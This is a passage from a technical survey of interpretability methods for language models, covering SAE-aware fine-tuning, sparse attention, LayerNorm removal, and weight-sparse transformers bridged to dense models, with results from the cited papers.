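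Suppose three features each have a threshold of 1, and their values before thresholding are 3, 0.8 and 0.6, so only the first is active. If an adapter doubles the vector that enters the SAE, and the SAE has no biases, the values become 6, 1.6 and 1.2. All three features are now active, so the reconstruction contains more detail, but the description is three times as long even though the SAE has not changed. The doubling does little harm to the model because later layers rescale their inputs.

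Adapters placed before a JumpReLU SAE can increase its number of active features (L0), which Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, describes as a way for adapters to "cheat". Penalizing L0 during fine-tuning is awkward because L0 gives no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by adapting only the layers after the SAE. A TopK SAE always has exactly $k$ active features, so adapters can go in any layer. In a model with several SAEs, an adapter after one SAE comes before the next, so the problem returns unless every later SAE has a fixed number of active features.

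When all the adapters come after the SAE, the SAE receives the same activations as before. Its features are active on the same tokens, so anything researchers have learned about what activates them still holds for the original model. Its reconstruction error is also unchanged, but it disrupts the adapted later layers less. The features may now affect the output differently than in the original model.

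### How much of the gap closes

Chen and colleagues adapted Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, varying the SAE's width, sparsity and layer, and the rank of the adapters. The loss gap fell by 30% to 55%, so around half of it or more remained in most settings. Adapting the models took less training than reaching the same loss with end-to-end SAEs.

The effect was much larger when they inserted several SAEs at once in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

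| SAEs inserted | Loss before adaptation | Loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55 nats | 2.45 nats |
| 7 | 7.83 nats | 2.78 nats |

A loss of 7.83 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 0.04%, which is about what it could achieve by ignoring the context and guessing from how common each token is. Adaptation raised that probability to about 6%. Going from three SAEs to seven added 4.28 nats to the loss before adaptation and only 0.33 afterwards. The adapters seem to correct much of the error that builds up through a stack of SAEs.

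Still, 2.78 nats is a poor result for Llama-3.1-8B. If the intact model had a loss of about 2 nats on the same text, which would be typical for its size, the seven SAEs would raise the loss by nearly 0.8 nats even after adaptation. They also cover only a fraction of the model's 32 layers.

Adaptation lowered the average loss but increased it on 37% of tokens. Some of these increases may be harmless, because a better imitation also copies more of the original model's mistakes.

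Adapting a single layer gave 88% of the total improvement, so a fairly simple correction was enough for most of it. The adapted model's activations also moved slightly closer to the original's, whereas end-to-end SAEs need an extra penalty to keep activations from drifting away. This is mildly reassuring, although two models can have similar activations and still use them differently.

### Side effects on features and abilities

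A smaller loss gap matters only if the SAE also becomes more useful for studying the model. SAEBench, a standard set of tests, measures this in several ways. One test checks whether switching off selected features can remove a false association a classifier has learned. Another checks whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving related facts alone. Chen and colleagues found improvements on SAEBench overall, but the scores for feature absorption and automated interpretability got slightly worse.

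*Feature absorption* happens when a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for "words that start with S" might not activate on the word "snake" because a feature for snakes already does. Anyone relying on the general feature would then miss some cases without knowing it. The scores for absorption and for written descriptions of features both depend mainly on when the features are active, which adapters after the SAE can't change. A small decline in these scores could therefore come from adapters before the SAE or from randomness in the scoring.

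Chen and colleagues also write that their method doesn't harm the model's general capabilities, but their results show a small drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The original Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0%, and the adapted model scored 68.8% with the SAE removed. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if they used all of them, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 1.2 points.

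A decline like this is unsurprising, because training only rewarded the adapted model for working with the SAE in place. The master weights in the two-weight quantization example went wrong for the same reason. One remedy would be to add a second KL term that compares the original model with the adapted model without its SAE:

$$\text{KL}\big(f_\theta\,\|\,f_{\theta+AB,\phi}\big) + \mu\,\text{KL}\big(f_\theta\,\|\,f_{\theta+AB}\big).$$

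This would require an extra pass through the model for every batch, and might leave less room for the first term to improve.

### Adjusting the autoencoder instead

Karvonen asked whether the model needs to change at all. Instead of adapting the model to the SAE, Karvonen trained the SAE in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it on its last 25 million tokens, with the model frozen. The loss for this final stage was

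$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{KL}},$$

with $\alpha$ recomputed for every batch. This makes the two terms equal in size, so the overall loss stays on the scale of the original reconstruction error and any sparsity penalty keeps its usual influence. The gradient has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant. Otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out, and the SAE would learn nothing from it.

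This short fine-tuning reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50% in Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly better than LoRA adapters placed in every layer and much better than adapters placed only after the SAE. Only adapters placed after the SAE can be used with JumpReLU SAEs, so most of the Gemma results of Chen and colleagues come from the weaker version of their method.

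The gains also overlapped, in that adding adapters to an already fine-tuned SAE hardly reduced the gap further. A small linear or nonlinear module after the SAE captured about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning it, and a rank-2 adapter on the SAE itself captured more than half. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAE training leaves a common kind of error that many methods can correct. The finding that adapting one layer gives 88% of the improvement fits this explanation.

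There is currently little reason to change the model for a single SAE, because fine-tuning the SAE gives the same improvement and leaves the original model available to study. However, this fine-tuning raises some SAEBench scores and lowers others. It also converged less well than full end-to-end training when only 20 features could be active per token.

These results don't settle what a more thorough change to the model could achieve. Chen and colleagues trained low-rank adapters in the model with the SAE frozen, while Karvonen trained the SAE with the model frozen. Training the model and the SAE together for longer might produce a closer match than either method. Karvonen's comparison also used one SAE at a time, whereas the strongest results for LoRA came from using several at once. Someone should fine-tune several SAEs jointly in a frozen model and compare the result with adapting the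 model. If fine-tuning the SAEs worked as well, much of the case for replacement-aware training by LoRA would be weaker.

### Making attention sparse

Another option is to simplify part of the model so that it needs less approximation. Attention is an obvious candidate, because SAEs and transcoders mostly describe one token at a time. A connection between features at two tokens may run through dozens of attention heads, and transcoders don't explain why those heads linked the tokens.

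For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, and uses the weights to average information from them. The weights come from the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Each token is therefore linked to all the earlier ones, however weakly. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each link a gate that is either open or closed:

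$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[A \odot \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\Big]V.$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors that the head already uses to compute its attention weights, and $\sigma$ turns their product into the probability that the gate is open. If the product is 2, the gate is open 88% of the time, and if it is $-4$, less than 2% of the time. $\odot$ multiplies each attention weight by its gate, so a closed gate blocks the link completely. The gates add no new parameters to the model, and a smooth approximation of the random choice lets gradients pass through them.

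Draye and colleagues then minimised the expected number of open gates while limiting how much prediction could suffer:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) \le \tau .$$

They solved this by alternating between two kinds of update on

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\,\min_\theta\; \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) - \tau\big)\Big].$$

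If the prediction loss is above the limit $\tau$, $\lambda$ rises and training concentrates on prediction. If the loss is below $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and training closes more gates. A KL penalty also keeps the predictions close to the original model's.

This approach would also be useful for transcoders. With an ordinary joint loss, researchers have to guess how heavily to weight mismatch against prediction loss, and the right weight may change during training. A constraint lets them set a limit on prediction loss in advance, and training then reduces the mismatch as far as it can within that limit.

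Draye and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small and used LoRA on the open model OLMo-7B. They allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 nats in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo, and both models finished within 0.01 of these limits. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44%. A head that reads 64 tokens has 2,080 possible links, so GPT-2 kept about five per head on average.

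The circuits that carry out particular tasks also became smaller. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a copied string of letters. Draye and colleagues ranked the attention heads by importance and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter over a wrong one. The sparse model needed nine of its 144 heads, while the original needed 61. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

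They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how the models complete "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from features about largeness to the answer "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. In both versions, more than 80% of the influence from input to output ran through the transcoders' features rather than their errors. The experiment therefore shows that the connections between features are much easier to trace in the sparse model, but not that transcoders fit it more closely.

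This is a large simplification for a small increase in loss, though the tests mostly used short texts. GPT-2 was trained on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512. In a preliminary test with 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B kept about 0.4% of its links, and both it and a dense version found hidden pieces of information with about 92% accuracy.

The sparse model's circuits were smaller than the original's and used mostly different links. On two tasks in GPT-2, 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. Among individual links, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they wanted training to reorganise the computation. But a circuit found in the sparse model may not exist in the original.

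### Removing LayerNorm

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) is a smaller part of a transformer, but it complicates almost every attempt to trace a computation. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the final output, it rescales the vector $x$ to a standard size:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Everything here except the division by $\sigma$ is linear and can be merged into neighbouring weight matrices. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. If one head writes a large vector into the residual stream, $\sigma$ rises and the contributions of all the other heads shrink. The connections between transcoder features, which Dunefsky and colleagues describe as the same for every input, are likewise constant only if one ignores this division.

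Researchers often do ignore it by treating $\sigma$ as a constant during analysis. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, instead put a constant $\bar\sigma$ into the model permanently:

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

This is a very simple replacement module, and the original GPT-2 small doesn't tolerate it. When Heimersheim froze every $\sigma$ at once, the loss stayed above 20 nats or training failed completely. Removing the layers gradually worked:

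1. Fine-tune for about 200 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Replace the LayerNorms before the MLPs, one at a time, with a short period of training after each.
3. Do the same for the inputs to attention, starting with queries and keys and then moving on to values, which proved more sensitive.
4. Replace the LayerNorm before the final output.
5. Remove a second constant used for the first token and for end-of-text markers, whose vectors are much larger than the rest.

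The process used about 500 million tokens. The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 nats on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 small reached 2.966 after the same amount of fine-tuning with its LayerNorms intact. The original GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.095, but this is a less fair comparison because it had no extra training on this kind of text. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 nats is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

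Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that encouraged vectors at different tokens to have similar sizes, since without it the larger models were unstable. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced the step-by-step schedule with one gate $g$ for all the layers:

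$$g\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma \;+\; (1-g)\cdot c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma \;+\; \beta .$$

The gate falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so the model moves from normal LayerNorm to fixed scaling. The constant $c$ is chosen to make the two versions match as closely as possible when the transition starts. These are the losses on OpenWebText, in nats, after fine-tuning:

| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | All removed in steps (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the final one removed by a gate (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed by a gate (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
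|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The increases are small in every column and don't grow steadily with model size. Baroni and colleagues found that the gap stayed about the same with longer fine-tuning, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

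Removing LayerNorm made one method of analysis exact. *Direct logit attribution* estimates each attention head's direct contribution to a token's score. In GPT-2 small, its average error was 49% of the size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero because the last step is linear. *Attribution patching*, a quick way to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another, didn't become more accurate, although researchers had partly blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Other nonlinearities must cause most of them.

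The fine-tuned models also lost a mechanism. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP that have large output weights but affect all tokens' scores about equally. They work through the final LayerNorm, where a large addition to the vector increases $\sigma$ and so shrinks the differences between the scores. Baroni and colleagues found that switching off the three most important ones raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect after LayerNorm removal, so someone who studied only the new model would conclude that these neurons do nothing. The new model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034.

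Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final LayerNorm matters for confidence. With it in place, multiplying the last vector by two changes nothing, because the division by $\sigma$ cancels the change. Without it, all the token scores $z_i$ double as well. If the correct token $y$ already has the highest score, larger scores always reduce the loss:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(s z)\Big|_{s=1} = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y < 0 .$$

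For example, if two possible tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.127 nats when the first is correct, and doubling the scores lowers it to 0.018. When the second is correct, doubling the scores raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. The model predicts most easy tokens correctly, so training keeps increasing the scores unless something limits their size. Kanavalau and colleagues therefore either kept the final LayerNorm or penalized final vectors whose size differed from a fixed target.

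In an extreme case, Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats on The Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three of the 10,000 text samples caused nearly all of the increase. They contained characters or combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on some individual tokens reached 5 million nats. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. With fixed scaling in place of LayerNorm, the last vector no longer has a standard size, so the scores can grow without limit. When Kanavalau and colleagues kept the final LayerNorm, the loss on The Pile was 2.53.

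### Which model should people try to explain?

All these methods are open to the objection that the fine-tuned model is no longer the one people wanted to understand. Karvonen notes that many researchers prefer to study an unmodified model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method. Heimersheim writes that nobody knows whether findings from a GPT-2 without LayerNorm apply to the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their models as stand-ins.

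The results justify that caution. GPT-2's confidence neurons stopped working when its LayerNorms were removed, and the sparse-attention version shares only about half of its most important heads with the original, though the overall loss hardly changed in either case. With LoRA, whether the objection applies depends on which part of the network is being studied. If all the adapters come after the SAE, the original and adapted models compute the SAE's input in the same way, so findings about that computation apply to both, but findings about how later layers use the features apply only to the adapted model.

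One reply is that a company can release the adapted model, so that an explanation of it describes the model people use and the original's behavior no longer matters. This is most convincing for LayerNorm removal and sparse attention, because the simplified parts are in the finished model rather than swapped in for analysis. Removing LayerNorm can also make a model somewhat faster. But in 2024 Heimersheim didn't expect companies to accept the increase in loss for models they sell, and the tests so far have mostly involved small or old models.

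After adapting a model to an SAE, the company would have to choose whether to use it with or without the SAE. With the SAE in place, all the information in that part of the residual stream passes through features people can inspect, but the model still has whatever loss gap remains after adaptation. Without the SAE, the model in Chen and colleagues' test lost 1.2 points on MMLU, and the SAE is again only an approximation of its activations. If the company uses this version, researchers need to measure the loss gap against the adapted model without its SAE, because that is the model they want to explain.

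The adaptation would also have to happen before the final safety tests, since it can change how the model behaves. Any later fine-tuning could make the replacements match the model less closely, so the company would have to check the match again. Investigators also couldn't use the adapted model to explain something an earlier version had done, such as giving dangerous advice, because they would need to study the weights that produced it.

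Heimersheim instead argues that nobody fully understands how any capable language model works, so understanding even a modified GPT-2 would be a major success. This is a good reason to build simplified models for research. It is less relevant to checking a particular system that a company wants to keep as it is, because the company would have to train something else to explain that system.

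## Can a separate sparse model be trained to stand in for a dense one?

Another approach leaves the dense model unchanged and trains a second language model beside it. Almost all of the second model's weights are zero, which makes its computations easier to trace, and it is trained to compute the same things as the dense model at every layer. If that works, people can study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI introduced the approach in November 2025, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Most of their experiments concern sparse models trained on their own, and the evidence that such models are readable is much stronger than the evidence that they can stand in for a dense one.

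### Training with most weights at zero

The OpenAI models resemble GPT-2 and predict Python code. Most have 8 layers and use vectors of 2,048 numbers. Each training step works like this:

1. Compute the gradient and update all the weights with an ordinary optimizer.
2. In every weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to exactly zero.
3. Lower the share of weights to keep a little, and go on to the next batch.

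The share of weights kept starts at 100% and usually falls linearly over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left at the end.

Unlike quantization-aware training, this method keeps no master copy of the weights in which small updates could add up. A removed weight starts again from zero at every step, so it returns only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. The optimizer still keeps running averages of the gradients for removed weights, which gives them some chance of returning. The learning rate also has to rise as the number of remaining weights falls, and without this the gradual schedule brought no benefit.

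The limit on activations is milder. Wherever an attention layer or MLP reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, only the quarter of the numbers with the largest absolute values pass through. The residual stream can stay dense, unlike in the TopK models of Takahashi and colleagues. One table of weights also stays dense. It adds a score for each possible next token given the current one. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

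At a fixed model size, increasing sparsity made the model more readable but worse at prediction. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and prediction. A larger model has more places to put each nonzero weight, and fewer nonzero weights per neuron.

### Finding circuits with learned masks

To measure readability, the OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of nodes and edges that can do the task alone. A node is one neuron, one number in an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

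Each node $i$ gets a trainable number $\tau_i$ that decides whether it stays. If it goes, its activation $x_i$ is frozen at its average $\bar{x}_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ if } \tau_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

The model's weights stay fixed while the $\tau_i$ are trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i ,$$

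where $c$ sets the price of keeping a node. For the step from 0 to 1, the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve, a variant of the straight-through estimator. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with about the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference comes from counting edges rather than nodes, because ten nodes that read from ten others in a dense model have 100 edges between them, even if only a few matter. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes and mostly found the same pattern in models trained on simple English stories. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.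 On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

The OpenAI team also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit's nodes from the model, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are both sufficient and necessary in this sense, although Drori found signs that a pruned circuit can still misrepresent how the full model does the task.

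### How one model closes a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The OpenAI team found a circuit for this with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

1. The first MLP computes two numbers at the opening quote. A "detector" neuron is positive for either kind of quote. A "type" neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
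2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key. The query at the last token is a roughly constant positive number, so the head attends mostly to the opening quote.
3. The head uses the type as its value, and so copies it to the last token.
4. A positive number there raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative number raises the score of the single one.

With a constant query $q$, and with $d_j$ and $v_j$ for the detector and the type at token $j$, the head's output is

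$$\sum_j \frac{e^{q d_j}}{\sum_k e^{q d_k}}\; v_j .$$

Suppose the text has 50 tokens, and $q d_j$ is 8 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. The opening quote then gets $e^8/(e^8+49)$, or 98%, of the attention. If $v_j$ is $+1$ at a double opening quote, $-1$ at a single one, and 0 elsewhere, the output is about $+0.98$ or $-0.98$, and the text in between hardly affects it.

The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. These parts may do other work too, but there are few enough edges for a person to check. Across the whole training set, one node that the circuit uses was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Other nodes had less clear activation patterns.

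The team worked out this circuit and two others by hand, choosing all three because they seemed simple. Each took about a day, partly because the pruning had left in nodes that did nothing useful.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The parts of this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, not counting some components that the team left out of the description. If this explanation is right, the model should close only one bracket where two are needed in a very long nested list, because the length dilutes the average. The full sparse model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability.

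That last result is a small reason to think that sparse and dense models solve the task in similar ways. Another is that token difficulty correlates between sparse and dense models about as strongly as it does between two dense models trained from different random seeds. However, both results concern behaviour, and different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

### Whether single weights have a meaning

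The circuits explain what some weights do in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a describable role across all of the training text. They took a random sample of nonzero weights from the MLPs and tested each one as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
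2. Have a language model write about 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to identify those places from the surrounding tokens.
3. Score each function by removing the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters, and then by doing the opposite.

Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the normal loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ the loss when it is kept only where the function $f$ is true. The share of the effect that $f$ accounts for is

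$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0} .$$

The same formula for "not $f$" shows how much of the effect lies in places that the function missed. For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If keeping it only where $f$ is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 90%. If keeping it only in the other places leaves a rise of 0.00095, those places account for just 5%. A weight passed if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%, and if the function was true in no more than half of all places. (Otherwise a function that is always true would get a perfect recovery.)

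The best function for each weight then had to work on text that the language model had not seen:

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample | Weights that passed reliably over ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

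Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. In that comparison, sparsity raised the reliable rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Testing on more text also widened the gap between sparse and dense models, which suggests many of the dense models' passes were due to luck.

One weight in the OpenAI model mattered at the Python keywords "import" and "from" and hardly anywhere else. A neuron that responds to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions distinguished several of them by the number of digits.

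Even so, 85% or more of the nonzero weights failed the test in both sparse models. Many of these have almost no effect on the loss, so there is little to describe. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed. The test also misses some meaningful weights, because the functions mostly check a token and its immediate neighbours. They can't easily express "inside an open string", which the quote circuit tracks. Passing the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. The pass rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

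### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

So far, interpreting a sparse model has explained only that model. To connect one to an existing dense model, the OpenAI team trained it together with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP, so a 4-layer model has eight. In bridge $i$, the encoder $f_i$ turns the dense model's residual stream at that point into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by the rule that keeps only the largest entries. The decoder $g_i$ is a linear map in the other direction.

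A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features are the sparse model's own activations. An ordinary SAE describes a single layer and does not show how that layer's features produce those of the next. With a bridge, the sparse model's weights specify this, and because most of them are zero, a person can follow the connections.

Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary prediction loss. The first compares the two models' activations. If $h_i^{\text{d}}$ and $h_i^{\text{s}}$ are the dense and sparse residual streams at place $i$, it is

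$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}),\, h_i^{\text{s}}\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}),\, h_i^{\text{d}}\big).$$

NMSE is a normalized squared error, usually the squared error divided by the squared size of the target. With that definition, the sparse model can't reduce the error just by shrinking its activations.

The other two terms use hybrid models. In one kind, the text goes through the dense model up to place $i$, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model does the rest. In the other kind, the sparse model goes first and the dense model finishes. Write $S_{\ge i}$ and $D_{\ge i}$ for the parts of the sparse and dense models from place $i$ to the output, and $y^{\text{d}}$ for the dense model's own prediction. Then

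$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{d}\to\text{s}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}}\,\|\,S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{s}\to\text{d}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}}\,\|\,D_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big).$$

If the switch comes before the third of the eight places, lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{d}\to\text{s}}$ requires the later parts of the sparse model to make the right predictions from what the dense model has computed by then. Lowering $\mathcal{L}_{\text{s}\to\text{d}}$ requires the first two parts of the sparse model to produce everything that the rest of the dense model needs. Like the KL term in the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues, this second loss penalizes missing features that matter to later layers but hardly affect the squared error.

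Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense parts. Eight parts allow $2^8 = 256$ mixtures, and each additional part doubles the number. The team trained only on hybrids that switch once between the sparse and dense models. Putting one sparse middle layer into the dense model requires two switches, so training did not cover that case.

### How bridges differ from ordinary distillation

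Ordinary distillation compares only outputs, so the student can use entirely different internal units, as the dense student of Korznikov and colleagues did. Bridges add a comparison before every attention layer and MLP, so the sparse model has to reach roughly the same intermediate results in the same order.

This is a big step towards mechanistic faithfulness, but the sparse model can still misrepresent the dense one in two ways. First, it can compute the same result differently between one bridge and the next. Like a transcoder, a sparse MLP can match a dense MLP's inputs and outputs while using different features inside. Second, the bridges are also trained, and an encoder may extract information that the dense model contains but never uses. For instance, the quote type could be readable from the dense model's activations only as a by-product of something else. Testing whether the dense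 model uses the quote type requires changing it in those activations.

### Two experiments on a dense model

The OpenAI team ran this kind of test twice, on one dense model with four layers. For each experiment they trained a separate 4-layer sparse model with bridges, found the circuit for one task, and picked a node in it by hand that seemed both important and meaningful. They then changed the node's activation and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense model. If $a_t$ is the node's activation at token $t$ and $a'_t$ its activation on a contrasting prompt, the change to the dense model at that token is

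$$\Delta h_t^{\text{d}} = s\,(a'_t - a_t)\,w ,$$

where $w$ holds the bridge's weights for that node, rescaled to allow for the different sizes of the two models' activations. The steering strength $s$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference).

The first experiment used the quote task. The sparse model's circuit resembled the one described above, and the node was a "quote type" channel at the input to the last attention layer. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. When the team steered towards a single quote, the dense model's probability of closing with one rose steeply.

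In the second experiment, the model had to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The node was a channel at the input to the last MLP, strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". The team gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and steered it towards `while True`. The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply than in the quote experiment, and they describe the edit as at least partly successful. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* plots both results on logarithmic scales, down to 1% for the quote and 0.01% for the colon, and gives no exact values.

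These results show that the bridges found directions in the dense model that affect its predictions in the expected way. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit. In the quote experiment, the dense model's later layers responded to a change in quote type, but the test didn't check whether the dense model's first MLP computes the type with one detector and one classifier, as the sparse model does. A simpler way to get a steering direction is to average the dense model's activations on each kind of prompt and take the difference. If that steered just as well, the bridge would have contributed little to the edit itself, and its value would lie in the circuit around the node.

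The paper doesn't report a loss gap for the hybrid models either, so readers can't tell how closely the two models match in general. The team acknowledges that this is preliminary evidence from 4-layer models on two easy tasks.

### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published another experiment with bridges, including any on a larger dense model. Drori's public code includes bridge training. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also hosts *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a 2-layer sparse model bridged to a small dense one and trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories, but its model card contains no results.

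Sparse models without bridges have become somewhat larger. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs. In the sparsest, 90% of the weights were zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero weights. The task is still narrow and artificial, and Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

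Sheng and Fu also give a reason to use bridges. They compared circuits from a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero, which had learned the same tasks without any link between them. They grouped the connections by layer, type of component and role, and took the ten most important groups in each model. On average, slightly fewer than three of the ten were the same, which is about what chance would give. A sparse model therefore can't be assumed to use the same parts of the network as a dense one just because it learned the same task. The two may still work in broadly the same way, since in one example that they examined closely, both models moved information along a similar path but with different components.

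Another line of work builds the sparse stand-in directly out of the dense model's weights. In Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, the method approximates each weight matrix by a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad \text{minimising } \; \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW - hAB\|_2^2 \;\text{ with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B ,$$

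where $h$ is a typical input. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others. The product takes the same inputs as the original matrix and gives its outputs in the same coordinates, so it fits into the dense model without a bridge.

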